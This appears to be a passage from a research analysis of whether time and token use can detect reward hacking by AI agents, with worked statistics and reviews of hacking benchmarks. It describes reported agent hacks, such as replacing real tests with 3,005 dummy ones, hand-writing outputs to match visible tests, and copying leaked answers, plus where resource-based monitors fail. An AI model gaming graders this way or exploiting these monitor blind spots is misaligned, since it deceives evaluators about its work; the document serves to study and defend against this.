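ln Tᵢⱼᵣ = βⱼ − τᵢ + δᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼᵣ

Here δ is the agent's particular advantage or disadvantage on the task, which stays the same across repeats. Running the agent ten times averages out ε but not δ. If the evaluator leaves δ out of the model, ten fast runs look like ten separate pieces of evidence when they could all have one innocent cause.

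Tasks also resemble each other. METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families, and Nguyen and Fithian gave each family its own effect on difficulty. In the earlier exam example, a candidate with a speed difference of 0.6 on five leaked items had a z of 2.4. If those items were agent tasks from one family, with a correlation of 0.3 between their residuals, the standard error would rise from 0.25 to 0.35 and the z would drop to 1.7. About 4% of honest agents would score at least that high, instead of 0.8%.

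Correctness is also related to response time. In the Iranian exam data, every model took longer on wrong answers than on right ones. Question difficulty may explain much of the difference, as the paper suggests, but an evaluator who compares passing runs only with other passing runs does not need to know how much.

### The anchoring problem

Even if all these assumptions held, a response-time model could miss an agent that always cheats. Suppose an agent takes a shortcut on each of 25 tasks, reducing its resource use by 70% each time, or 1.2 on the log scale. Fitting the model would raise the agent's estimated speed by 1.2 and lower its expected resource use by the same amount, so the residuals would look like those of an honest agent. In practice, the reduction would vary between tasks, but honest agents' resource use is uneven too.

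Secure tasks solve this by showing how fast the agent is when it cannot cheat. With α = 2, comparing the 25 compromised tasks with only five secure ones would give a z of about 4.9. Statisticians use the term "anchors" for items whose known properties fix a scale in this way.

The problem also arises across agents. If they all take the same shortcut on a task, the task's estimated time intensity will be too low, as it would be for a leaked exam item that many candidates had seen.

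*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) contains a more general version of this result for reinforcement learning with an automatic grader. A monitor that sees only the training record cannot distinguish a case in which every accepted answer is correct from one in which some are hacks, because the record would be the same in both. Its detection rate in the second case therefore equals its false alarm rate in the first. A check based on time or other resources needs information from outside the record, such as a secure task or good evidence that hacks use fewer resources.

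Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested how the pattern of misbehaviour affects detection, using models' answers rather than their time or resource use. They told language models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, which raised the models' scores for refusing harmful requests. At a false positive rate of 10%, a statistic that measures inconsistency in answers detected 90% of cases where a model changed its behaviour in only one category of harm. It detected 97% of cases where a trigger phrase caused the change, but only 35% where the model was extra cautious throughout. Comparing each model with its own earlier ability estimate detected 84% of the cases where the model was extra cautious throughout.

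An agent's past speed could serve as a similar reference, provided its earlier runs were honest and the model, scaffold and settings have not changed. Otherwise, an honest speedup would look the same as one from cheating.

Exam boards can sometimes estimate time intensities from candidates who took the exam before any questions leaked, but such clean respondents are rare in AI evaluation. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, looked for models too old to have seen a benchmark's questions in training. In a data set of 12 models and 11 benchmarks, they found no such model for nine of the benchmarks. A larger set of 69 models included a few, but these were so much weaker than the others that the comparison gave contradictory results. Looking for clean tasks is therefore more practical.

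### Sealed variants and private tasks

A sealed variant is the same task with the suspected shortcut removed, like the log-search task without its index file. Comparing an agent's log time or resource use on the two versions cancels out its speed and most of the task's time intensity. If each run has a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log scale, the difference between two runs, one on each version, has a standard error of 0.42. A shortcut that saves 1.2 on that scale would give a z of 2.8 on a single task.

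Xiao and Cheng applied the same idea to accuracy, comparing scores on original questions with scores on paraphrases. They tested it on models that earlier researchers had deliberately contaminated. Training on the original questions raised accuracy on them by 19 percentage points relative to the paraphrases, and the check flagged 75% of the models trained this way. It flagged neither of the two control models.

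Two of their findings carry over to sealed tasks. Changing a question can make it harder for all models. On the benchmark HellaSwag, even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases, so Xiao and Cheng had to subtract the gap for a clean model. Similarly, removing a project's version history could slow down an honest agent that would have read it to understand the code. The evaluator should first measure this effect on runs that a reviewer has found honest.

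A variant can also be compromised. Models trained on the paraphrases did at least as well on them as on the original questions, so comparing the two sets did not detect these models. Comparing their scores on the paraphrases and on newly written questions did, with a gap of 33 points.

New, unpublished tasks are the agent equivalent of those questions, because their solutions are not online. Tasks built from old bugs are an exception, as NIST points out, since an agent with internet access may find the original fix. Private tasks can also have a grader that is easy to fool, so they are secure only against leaked answers until someone has checked the environment too.

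The time intensity of a new task is also unknown. When Smékal predicted an agent's costs on one task from its costs on four others, the typical error was 161%. A single run of the new task, which cost 11 cents, cut the error to 36%, and ten runs cut it to 25%. Data from other tasks are so poor a substitute that at least one honest run of the task itself is needed.

### Human completion times

The time a task takes people is an attractive anchor because an agent's shortcuts cannot change it. METR already uses human time this way to measure ability. Skilled professionals made over 800 timed attempts at its tasks, which took 2,529 hours in total, and each AI agent attempted each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues then fitted this equation:

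P(success) = σ(k(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the average time taken by the people who succeeded, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Each agent has its own slope k and time horizon h. The predicted success rate is 50% when t equals h, which was about 110 minutes for o3. Human time replaces the difficulty parameter that an exam model would estimate from the respondents.

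An evaluator could predict cost similarly, by regressing the log of agents' costs on the log of human time. This would help when all the agents take the same shortcut, since the task would cost much less than the regression predicts from its human time. It would not expose an agent that cheats on everything, because the regression still has to estimate a speed for each agent, and that agent would be estimated as fast.

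Another possible sign of an agent that copies answers is that its resource use should hardly increase with human time, because copying takes about as long for a two-hour task as for a ten-minute one. But the resource use of honest agents doesn't follow human time closely either. When Bai and colleagues compared token use with expert estimates of human time, the Kendall correlation was only 0.32, where 1 would mean that the two put tasks in the same order.

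The answer also depends on who does the task. On a small set of METR's own software tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Variation in this ratio adds noise to the regression, which could absorb only a constant ratio.

Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis also suggests that difficulty for AI does not rise evenly with log human time. They replaced METR's straight line relating the two with a flexible curve, and their models predicted success better on all 12 of their measures. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is a much smaller step for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

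They studied whether the AI systems succeeded but not how long the systems took, so time and resource use may follow a different curve. Before relying on human time as a predictor, an evaluator should plot agents' time and resource use against it and check that the line rises at a similar rate throughout.

If human time predicts a task's log cost with a standard deviation of 0.8, and variation between runs has a separate standard deviation of 0.3, a shortcut that saves 70% on one task gives a z-score of only −1.4. Averaging over ten such tasks would give a z-score of about −4.4, assuming that errors are independent and the agent's speed is known from secure tasks. Human times are therefore better suited to finding a group of compromised tasks than to judging a single run.

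### No direct test so far

No published work appears to have tested the lognormal model, or any preknowledge test built on it, on reward hacking by agents. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) comes closest. Its detector, TRACE, looks for unusually low reasoning effort but does not model response times.

Suitable data may already exist. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines eleven public data sets on reward hacking, with 92,761 rows in one format, to test language models as monitors. Those that kept token counts or timestamps could also serve to test a response-time model. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) has 3,632 exploit runs and 2,352 legitimate ones from 331 environments. A test could proceed as follows:

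1. Fit the lognormal model to half of the legitimate passes, with a time intensity for each environment and a speed for each agent.
2. Calculate residuals for the remaining legitimate passes and for the exploit runs that passed.
3. Calculate the AUC, and the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 5%.

Each environment has only about seven legitimate runs on average, so the time intensity estimates would be rough. For comparison, a GPT-5.4 monitor that saw only the agents' actions and the resulting output had an AUC of 0.92 on these runs and caught 44% of the exploits at a 5% false positive rate.

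## Whether shortcuts are cheaper than honest work

Time and resource checks can only catch reward hacking that saves time or resources. In Toton and Maynes's experiment, the students who had studied the questions beforehand were much faster, but their studying wasn't timed. An agent usually has to find its shortcut during the run, and it may do a lot of honest work first.

Suppose an honest success at a task costs H. A hacked run costs w for ordinary work before the agent turns to the shortcut, s for finding the shortcut and e for carrying it out. The hack then changes the log cost by:

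ln((w + s + e) / H)

Carrying out a shortcut often takes little time or compute, since an agent can copy a file or edit a test with a single command. How much the agent saves therefore depends mostly on how early it switches from honest work to the shortcut and how long it has to search for one.

### More reward hacking on longer tasks

Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark gives indirect evidence that agents use shortcuts to save work. Its four families of tasks are building data pipelines, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing data sets from several files. Each family has six steps, which agents attempt separately or in chains. Thaman ran each of 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on 40 separate tasks and 35 chains. A grader checks whether the output is correct, and fixed rules are used separately to search the log for signs of reward hacking, such as reading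 the grader's files or editing a protected script.

Every step has a standard and a hard variant. The hard variants contain up to ten times as much data, and the median honest success on them took 23 tool calls instead of 12. According to Thaman, the available shortcuts stayed the same. All 13 models hacked more often on the hard variants, including these six:

| Model | Hacking rate, standard | Hacking rate, hard |
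|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| Average of all 13 models | 4.6% | 9.2% |

The average rate doubled while the honest work nearly doubled. The increases for the two Claude models could be due to chance, but an increase in all 13 models is very unlikely to be.

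Thaman concludes that agents hack when the honest solution becomes complex enough relative to the shortcut. However, the hard variants also had tighter time and memory limits, adversarial inputs and more hidden checks. Honest work was therefore more likely to fail as well as longer, and an agent might cheat because it expects to fail, however much effort the shortcut takes. The results for chains also fit this explanation. Reward hacking rises sharply once a chain has five steps, and in every family the fifth step is the first whose result the agent cannot check for itself.

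Thaman's hardening experiment suggests that expecting to fail is not the only reason agents take shortcuts. It combined four defences: moving the grader's files out of reach, randomising intermediate outputs, verifying each step and protecting the evaluation software. Across all models and tasks, the rate of reward hacking fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. If agents had mostly hacked tasks they could not do, removing the shortcuts should have lowered the success rate noticeably, though by less than the 5.7-point fall in hacking, because the grader already rejected some hacked outputs, such as invented results. Many of the agents that took a shortcut could apparently have done the work.

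None of this measures the resources that hacked runs used. Thaman gives the median number of tool calls for honest successes but not for hacks. Still, a given shortcut would be easier to detect against the longer baseline. Suppose a hacked run takes six tool calls in total, and the log of the honest number of calls has a standard deviation of 0.34, as the log of cost does in Bai and colleagues' repeated runs. The standardized residual would be −2.0 against a 12-call baseline and −4.0 against a 23-call one. A check on resource use should therefore work best on long tasks, where agents also hack more often.

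### Token use in SWE-Marathon

In the most direct comparison, Desai and colleagues report that attempted exploits in SWE-Marathon used 0.05 to 0.45 times as many total tokens as honest runs on the same task. This is a reduction of 0.8 to 3.0 on the natural log scale. With a standard deviation of 0.34, the standardized residuals would be between −2.3 and −8.8. If a typical exploit run fell in the middle of that range, a check with a 5% false positive rate would catch nearly all such runs.

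The runs come from an audit in which a language model helped score each of the 1,300 logs for suspicious behaviour. In 179 runs (13.8%), the agent took at least one action that looked like an exploit. In 132 of them (10.2% of all runs), the submitted work contained a deliberate bypass of the grader. The benchmark's defences caught all 132, so none earned a reward. In the other 47 runs, the agent probed the grader or drafted a bypass without submitting one, so it still had to do the task after spending resources on the search.

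There are three reasons to doubt that the ratios of 0.05 to 0.45 reflect what an agent saves by hacking. The first is that Desai and colleagues compare runs on the same task but do not say whether they matched them by agent. GPT-5.5 in the Terminus 2 scaffold did an unusual amount of reward hacking, which accounted for 24 of its 42 classified failures. It also used unusually few tokens, with a median run about 0.05 times that of the benchmark as a whole.

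The comparison also mixes passes and failures. No configuration of model and scaffold passed more than 30% of its runs, so most of the honest runs must have failed. On the robotics task, passing runs used about a quarter as many tokens as failing ones, so an honest success's token use would look as low as that of the exploits if the evaluator compared it with failures.

Total tokens also exaggerate the saving from a shorter run, because they grow faster than the number of calls.

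How long an agent works before switching to a shortcut also varies widely. Desai and colleagues describe a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro had to rewrite Kubernetes, a large system for managing software containers, in Rust. After about 25 steps, the agent decided that the task was infeasible. It wrote a build script that would empty the real tests and add 3,005 dummy ones, just over the 3,000 passing tests that the grader required. Several attempts like this took 30 to 40 steps or more. That would be long for an exploit in a short coding task, but the median run in SWE-Marathon has 2,347 steps.

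Other agents switched much later. GPT-5.5 worked on a C compiler until about step 513, then began to produce handwritten outputs that matched the visible tests. On a task to extend a WebAssembly interpreter (software that runs programs in a compact format designed for web browsers), Gemini 3.5 Flash did substantial honest work before planning its exploit at step 1,505. It replaced the code that should recognise invalid programs with code that recognised the invalid examples in the test suite. This probably saved little, and perhaps nothing, compared with an honest success.

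### Hacks that begin late in a run

*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of spontaneous hacks. Each of 17 models attempted each of 38 research tasks once, with no instruction to hack. The models hacked 105 times, and every model hacked at least three tasks. The hacking rate was 30.5% on open-ended research tasks, such as training a classifier and reporting its accuracy, and 2.9% on narrower tasks, such as speeding up an encryption program.

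A language model searched 57 of the hacked runs for the first step at which the agent showed a tendency to exploit the evaluation. It found one in 51 runs. The median position of this step was 71% of the way through the run, and 30 of the 51 hacks began in the final third. In 27 cases, the trigger was something the agent had observed, such as readable test labels. *BenchShield* (2026) examined 456 runs, 314 of which contained reward hacking, and similarly found that agents typically did legitimate work first and exploited the evaluation partway through.

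These positions are relative to the length of the hacked run, so they don't show how many steps a hack saves over an honest run. A successful shortcut often ends the run, which places it near the end. When o3 solved the log search in two calls instead of about eight, the copying took place in the last call. Huang and colleagues' hacked runs had a median length of eight recorded steps, so a hack at the median position began around the sixth. These hacks would save most of the steps if honest runs on the same tasks took 30, but almost none if honest runs took nine. Huang and colleagues do not report this comparison.

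What matters for detection is how much of the honest work an agent does before switching. The table assumes that finding and carrying out the shortcut costs 5% as much as an honest success, that log costs have a standard deviation of 0.34, and that the evaluator knows the honest average exactly:

| Share of honest work done first | Change in log cost | Average residual | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
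| 10% | −1.90 | −5.6 | over 99% |
| 30% | −1.05 | −3.1 | 93% |
| 50% | −0.60 | −1.8 | 55% |
| 70% | −0.29 | −0.8 | 21% |
| 90% | −0.05 | −0.2 | 7% |
| 100% | +0.05 | +0.1 | 4% |

The check catches an agent about half the time if it switches to a shortcut halfway through. An agent that finishes an honest attempt, sees it fail and then alters the tests is slightly less likely to trigger the check than an honest agent.

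### One hacking command among hundreds

In HackBench, the collection of hacked research runs in *Aligning Autoresearch*, the hack can be a small part of the log. The 169 runs have a median of 264 commands and a median of one hacking command. The median share of hacking commands per run is 0.6%, although one run has 383 hacking commands.

A long run can dilute a saving in the same way. If a hack lets the agent skip ten of 264 commands, and every command costs about the same, the log cost falls by 0.04 and the residual is only −0.1. To reach the 1% cut-off of −2.3, the hack would have to cut the run's cost by about 55%. A check on the whole run would easily miss a shortcut that skips one small part of a large project.

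The number of hacking commands does not measure how much time and compute a hack saves. One command can write a file of invented results in place of hours of training. Another, run after all the training is done, can change how the grader averages the scores. HackBench counts each as one command, but only the first greatly reduces the time and compute the run uses.

HackBench also cannot show how much a typical hack saves, because 128 of its hacked runs are partly artificial. *Aligning Autoresearch* started with real logs, used a language model to insert hacking commands, and then updated later outputs to match. All the original commands stayed in the log, so an inserted hack lengthens a run even if a real agent would have used it to avoid most of the work. These runs also make up three quarters of the collection, so the median of one hacking command may reflect how the hacks were inserted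 more than what agents do.

The other 41 runs contain natural hacks by GPT-5.5 or GLM-5.2. Researchers could compare these runs with honest runs by the same models on the same tasks, but *Aligning Autoresearch* uses the collection only to test how well language models find the hacking commands.

### Sorting shortcuts by their effect on cost

The examples in these studies fall into three groups, depending on how much honest work a shortcut replaces. The groupings are predictions from how the shortcuts work, not measurements:

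| Expected effect on total cost | Shortcut | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | Copying a finished answer found early | Replaces nearly the whole solution |
| Lower | Inventing results for an expensive stage | Skips the computation |
| Lower | Writing a program that passes the tests but has no real logic | Skips most of the design and debugging |
| Lower | Evaluating with a smaller model than the task requires | Shortens the computation |
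| About the same | Adding the test data to the training data | The agent still trains a model |
| About the same | Comparing a new method with a deliberately weak baseline | The agent still runs both methods |
| About the same | Reporting the best saved version of a model instead of the final one | The training is already complete |
| Higher | Trying many analyses and reporting one significant result | Adds analyses |
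| Higher | Putting up to ten copies of the test data into the training data | Adds data to process |
| Higher | Altering the tests after a full honest attempt fails | Adds the exploit to the cost of the attempt |

Some shortcuts can move between groups. Altering the tests uses few resources if the agent does it at the start of a run, but adds to the total if the agent does it at the end. Whether a shortcut saves resources also depends on which resource is measured. Evaluating with a smaller model should reduce tool time, but it might not change the number of tokens the agent writes. If the goal is the best possible score rather than a pass mark, an agent may keep working after its hack until the budget runs out, so even a very efficient shortcut might not shorten the run.

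Shortcuts also differ in how much effort they take to find. In an audit of ten benchmarks, Wang and colleagues found 219 flaws, most of which affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. The nine-line file that makes SWE-bench tests pass requires no reasoning about the individual bug, so a model that already knows the trick can use it immediately. Other flaws require a new exploit for each task. An agent that has to discover the flaw, work out how the grader behaves and test the exploit could use more time and resources than an easy honest solution would take.

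Many hacks on software and data tasks appear to take fewer resources than honest work. In Thaman's benchmark, the most common exploit was skipping or faking a required stage (31% of exploits), followed by using leaked information (24%). In *Terminal Wrench*, a collection of hacked tasks for agents that work in a command shell, 2,243 of 3,632 exploit runs (62%) passed the tests with a program that had no real logic.

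Time and resource signatures are less useful for detecting shortcuts in research tasks. Huang and colleagues report that models trained text classifiers on the test labels, which takes about as much computation as honest training. In another task, the agent had to build an evaluation for a model, and a lenient evaluation with leaked answers might take as long to write as a fair one. Some research shortcuts should still take little time or computation. For example, on a summarisation task that rewarded overlap with a reference summary and didn't penalise length, an agent could submit the source text instead of a summary.

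Better defences may also remove the shortcuts that use the fewest resources first. Desai and colleagues designed their checks so that obvious shortcuts would take at least as many resources as the intended solution. If this works, the hacks that still get through will tend to be resource-intensive, and a resource check will miss them. Such a check should therefore be more useful on an ordinary benchmark with weak defences than on a carefully protected one.

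### A fair comparison using Terminal Wrench

*Terminal Wrench* has the data for a much better test of whether hacks are cheaper, because it contains exploit runs and legitimate runs on the same tasks. Its creators started with 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks and added an instruction to look for ways to pass without solving the task as intended. After more than 40,000 attempts, they selected 395 candidate tasks for further attacks and confirmed 331 as hackable. The collection has full logs from three models:

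| Model | Exploit runs | Legitimate runs, ordinary prompt | Legitimate runs, hacking prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,119 | 614 | 1,027 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,495 | 984 | 38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,018 | 754 | 151 |
| Total | 3,632 | 2,352 | 1,216 |

Comparing the average cost of all exploit runs with that of all legitimate ones would be misleading, since easy tasks and cheap models could be more common in one group. The comparison should be made within each combination of task and model:

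1. Take the log of each run's output tokens, total tokens, tool calls and time, as far as the logs contain them.
2. For each combination of task and model, subtract the average log cost of the legitimate runs from that of the exploit runs.
3. Average these differences. To estimate the uncertainty, resample whole tasks, because results from different models on the same task are related.
4. Calculate how often a random exploit run costs less than a random legitimate run from the same combination. This is the AUC of a check that uses only cost.
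5. Repeat the analysis for each type of exploit.

The 957 combinations of task and model average about four exploit runs and two or three legitimate ones each. If log costs have a standard deviation of 0.34, the difference in mean log cost between exploit and legitimate runs has a standard error of about 0.27 for one combination. A saving of 70%, or 1.2 on the log scale, would be clear even in a single combination. A 20% saving would be too small to detect that way but would show up in the average over hundreds of combinations.

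The average could still hide important differences between tasks. Suppose exploits use 70% fewer resources than honest work on half of the tasks and 50% more on the other half. The average log difference would be −0.40, the same as if exploits saved 33% on every task. But a check for low resource use would catch many exploits on the first half and almost none on the second. This is why the analysis by type of exploit matters. Writing programs with no real logic should take fewer resources than solving the task honestly, while replacing system programs to deceive the grader, which happened in 428 runs, could take considerable effort.

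The hacking prompt is the main problem with this comparison. It gives the agent a reason to skip the honest attempt, which reduces the time and resources an exploit run uses, but it also instructs the agent to search for weaknesses, which increases them. An agent that hacks on its own initiative might neither skip the honest attempt nor search for weaknesses.

Using the 1,216 legitimate runs under the same prompt as the baseline would partly solve this problem, because it removes the difference in instructions. But some of these agents may have searched for an exploit before solving the task properly. Their runs would then take more time and resources than ordinary honest ones, which would exaggerate how much hacking saves. Claude Opus 4.6 also produced 84% of these runs, so this baseline would be very little help in judging Gemini 3.1 Pro. If Claude's exploits took less time and fewer resources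 than both sets of its legitimate runs, the result would be fairly convincing for that model.

No published work, including *Terminal Wrench*, appears to compare the resources agents use when they take shortcuts with those they use when they do the work. Thaman's logs would be a useful second source, because they record resource use and the agents hacked without being told to. The logs also cover versions of the same tasks with the shortcuts removed, which would show how much the same models use when they have to do the work.

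## False positives and models that are honestly fast

Even if most shortcuts use less time or fewer resources than honest work, most of the low-usage runs an evaluator finds may be honest. Suppose a check has a TPR of 30% and an FPR of 5%, close to the rates for a single answer in the exam example. An evaluator applies it to 1,000 passing runs, 50 of which are hacks. The check flags 15 of the hacks and about 47 of the 950 honest runs, so about three quarters of its flags are wrong.

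The result depends heavily on how common hacks are and on the threshold. If the residuals of hacked and honest runs are both normal with the same spread, lowering the FPR to 1% also lowers the TPR, to about 11%:

| FPR | TPR | Hacks among 1,000 runs | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 50 | 15 | 47 | 24% |
| 5% | 30% | 200 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
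| 1% | 11% | 50 | 6 | 10 | 38% |
| 1% | 11% | 200 | 23 | 8 | 74% |

Even the check in the first row helps an evaluator decide which runs to read. The 62 runs it flags include 15 hacks, while a random sample of 62 would include about three. But the check is almost useless for ruling out hacking. Of the 938 runs it does not flag, 35 are hacks, or 3.7%, compared with 5% of all runs.

The exam simulations by Severo and colleagues show how strongly the base rate matters. When 5% of students had preknowledge, 13% to 15% of the flags were correct, compared with 85% to 88% when 35% of students had it. Part of this improvement came from a drop in the model's false positive rate, from 22% to between 6% and 8%. If the error rates had stayed the same, about 63% of flags would have been correct in the 35% case. The best cut-off for flagging a student also fell, from an estimated cheating probability of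 almost 100% when cheating was rare to between 66% and 79% when 70% of students cheated.

Severo and colleagues also work backwards from the share of students flagged to the share who cheated. For agents, if p is the share of passing runs that are hacks, the calculation is:

p = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the first row of the table, 6.25% of runs are flagged, which gives p = (0.0625 − 0.05) / 0.25, or 5%. An evaluator can therefore estimate how many runs are hacks without knowing which ones. But the estimate is sensitive to the assumed FPR. If the true FPR were 6% and the evaluator still assumed 5%, the estimate would be 88 hacks instead of 50.

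### A model twice as fast as its baseline

An FPR of 5% holds only if the baseline is right for the model under test. Suppose log times have a standard deviation of 0.5. A 5% threshold then flags runs that take less than 44% of the baseline's typical time. A new model that is honestly twice as fast typically takes 50%, just above the cut-off, so ordinary variation pushes many of its runs below it:

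- Halving the time lowers the log time by ln 2, or 0.69, which is 1.39 standard deviations.
- The cut-off is 1.64 standard deviations below the old average, so it is only 0.26 below the new one.
- About 40% of a normal distribution is more than 0.26 standard deviations below its mean.

The check would flag about 400 of 1,000 honest passes. Less noisy data make this worse because they raise the threshold. With a standard deviation of 0.34, the threshold is 57% of the typical time, and the check flags 65% of the new model's honest runs.

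Re-estimating the model's speed solves the problem. The evaluator adds 0.69 to the old estimate, the average residual returns to zero, and 5% of honest runs fall below the threshold again. But the same correction would hide an agent that takes a shortcut on every task, and an agent that cheats on some tasks gets part of it. The table assumes that a shortcut saves 70% of the time and that the evaluator estimates speed from a large number of tasks, honest and hacked alike:

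| Share of tasks hacked | Average residual of hacked runs | TPR at the 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | −2.4 | 78% |
| 10% | −2.2 | 70% |
| 25% | −1.8 | 56% |
| 50% | −1.2 | 33% |
| 75% | −0.6 | 15% |
| 100% | 0 | 5% |

If evaluators keep an old speed baseline as models improve, it flags honest progress as suspicious. If they update the baseline using a new model's runs, it may count cheating as normal speed. They can avoid this tradeoff by using secure tasks, where shortcuts are blocked, to measure how fast the model works honestly.

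### How quickly honest costs change

A new model can realistically use about half the time or tokens its predecessor did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. In simulations of response speed, Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task and scored 72.6%, while Sol took 75 minutes and scored 65.7%. *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports that in coding, Astra used a third of Sol's tokens per task at maximum reasoning effort and scored seven points higher.

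Not every new model uses less. Anthropic described Fable 5 as more token-efficient than past Claude models in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Its successor, Fable 5.1, used about 1.7 times as many output tokens at maximum effort, as Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on its release. Here is what each change would do to a check that still used the previous model's baseline, with a standard deviation of 0.5:

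| New model and measure | Use compared with predecessor | Honest runs flagged at a nominal 5% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, time on OSWorld 2.0 | 0.53 | 35% |
| GPT-6 Astra, tokens on coding tasks | 0.33 | 71% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, output tokens on a mixed set of tests | 1.7 | 0.3% |

These ratios are averages over all tasks, including failures, so the change for passing runs could differ. The low rate for Fable 5.1 is also a problem, because the outdated baseline makes hacks harder to detect. A shortcut that saves 70% would have an average residual of −1.3 instead of −2.4, and the true positive rate would drop from 78% to 38%.

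Measuring in dollars instead of tokens can reverse the result. Astra cost about 15% more per coding task than Sol despite using far fewer tokens, because its prices per token were 2.5 times as high. A dollar-based check would have flagged hardly any of the runs that a token-based check flagged. Reasoning effort matters even more than model generation here, since Fable 5.1's token use varied elevenfold between its lowest and highest effort settings.

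Lower resource use can also mean less thorough work. On GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, Artificial Analysis counted 24 turns per task for Astra and 45 for Sol, and Astra's rating was about 45 Elo points lower. An agent can do a quick, mediocre job and pass a lenient grader without cheating.

Over longer periods, the tokens and money needed to reach a given score have fallen faster. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that in April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens at high effort to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score at low effort with about 5 million. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given score on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering fell five- to tenfold a year between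 April 2024 and November 2025, which means it halved every four to five months.

However, an evaluator should not simply discount an old baseline by this amount, because part of the fall comes from cheaper hardware and competition between providers, which don't reduce the number of tokens a task requires. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold annual reduction to better algorithms. The rate also differed by score. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, prices fell 31-fold a year for the strongest group of models and 1.7-fold for the weakest.

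These figures measure the price of getting the same performance from a newer and often smaller model. An evaluator who always tests frontier models instead saw the price of running these benchmarks rise between threefold and eighteenfold a year. An evaluator therefore needs honest runs from each new model, at the settings used in the test.

### Honest speed on particular tasks

An evaluator can recognise a general speed-up because it affects all tasks. If a new model uses half the time and resources on 50 tasks at once, its general speed is an obvious explanation, but a similar drop on only three tasks needs a separate explanation. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about exams, where a rising share of correct answers to an item can mean that the item has leaked or that abler people took the exam that day. They therefore adjust for ability before looking for changes in individual items.

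A model may finish quickly for an innocent reason, such as knowing a faster technique. Suppose the task is to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100. Adding them one by one takes 99 additions, but someone who knows the formula n(n + 1)/2 can multiply 50 by 101 and get 5,050 in seconds. Someone who saw the answer beforehand can also give it in seconds. Both are correct, and their times may be identical.

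An agent can also be honestly fast because it has solved many similar problems or finds a better solution than the task's author had in mind. For example, an author might allow an hour for a program to compare every pair of records, but a program that sorts the records first might finish in a minute. Human effort is an especially poor guide to how little effort an honest agent needs. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation said in OpenAI's announcement that Astra used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments. A rule that flagged every run with fewer actions than the human baseline would have flagged Astra on nearly every level.

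In the extended lognormal model, these advantages are part of δ, which measures how unusually fast an agent is on one task. Suppose δ has a standard deviation of 0.4 across honest agents and tasks, and repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.3. An evaluator who sets a 5% threshold using only the variation between runs would flag 16% of honest runs. Averaging ten runs per task would make this worse, flagging 35% of honest agent-task pairs, because averaging reduces the variation between runs but not the variation in δ.

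A stricter time threshold may not help either. Suppose 1,000 passing runs include 50 that copied a leaked answer and 50 that used an efficient technique, and both groups have the same distribution of times. Lowering the threshold flags fewer ordinary honest runs, but it also excludes copied and efficient runs at equal rates. At best, about half of the flags will be correct, however low the threshold is.

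### Knowledge and memorised answers

Training is supposed to give a model knowledge, so having seen related material is not cheating. The useful distinction is whether what the model learned works beyond the benchmark question. If the question asks for the sum from 1 to 100, a model that has only memorised the answer, 5,050, can't use it to find the sum from 1 to 137, whereas the formula for adding consecutive numbers gives both.

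*Upon Repeated Reflection* applied this idea to people on Mechanical Turk, an online labour market where many participants had already seen the same psychology questions. In one well-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and participants have to work out the price of the ball. The intuitive answer is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. On the original question, intuitive answers were only 0.1 standard deviations faster than correct ones, as one would expect if some people remembered the correct answer and others remembered the wrong one.

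A version that asked about the bat instead was more revealing. People who still answered about the ball were much faster than those who answered about the bat. The faster group had apparently recalled an answer to the old question. Response time helped show this only because the changed question made recall visible as a mistake.

OpenAI took a comparable precaution with ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI was concerned that models might have been exposed to the older vulnerabilities, so it built a new version with vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. Astra's knowledge goes up to April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra scored 39% on the new version, and Sol's score fell from 78.5% on the old version to 5.5% on the new one.

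The new vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit, so the lower scores do not show how much either model had memorised. But Astra still did far better than Sol while using far fewer output tokens, which means its efficiency on these tasks cannot come entirely from memorised answers. A check based on Sol's token use could still have flagged many of Astra's successes.

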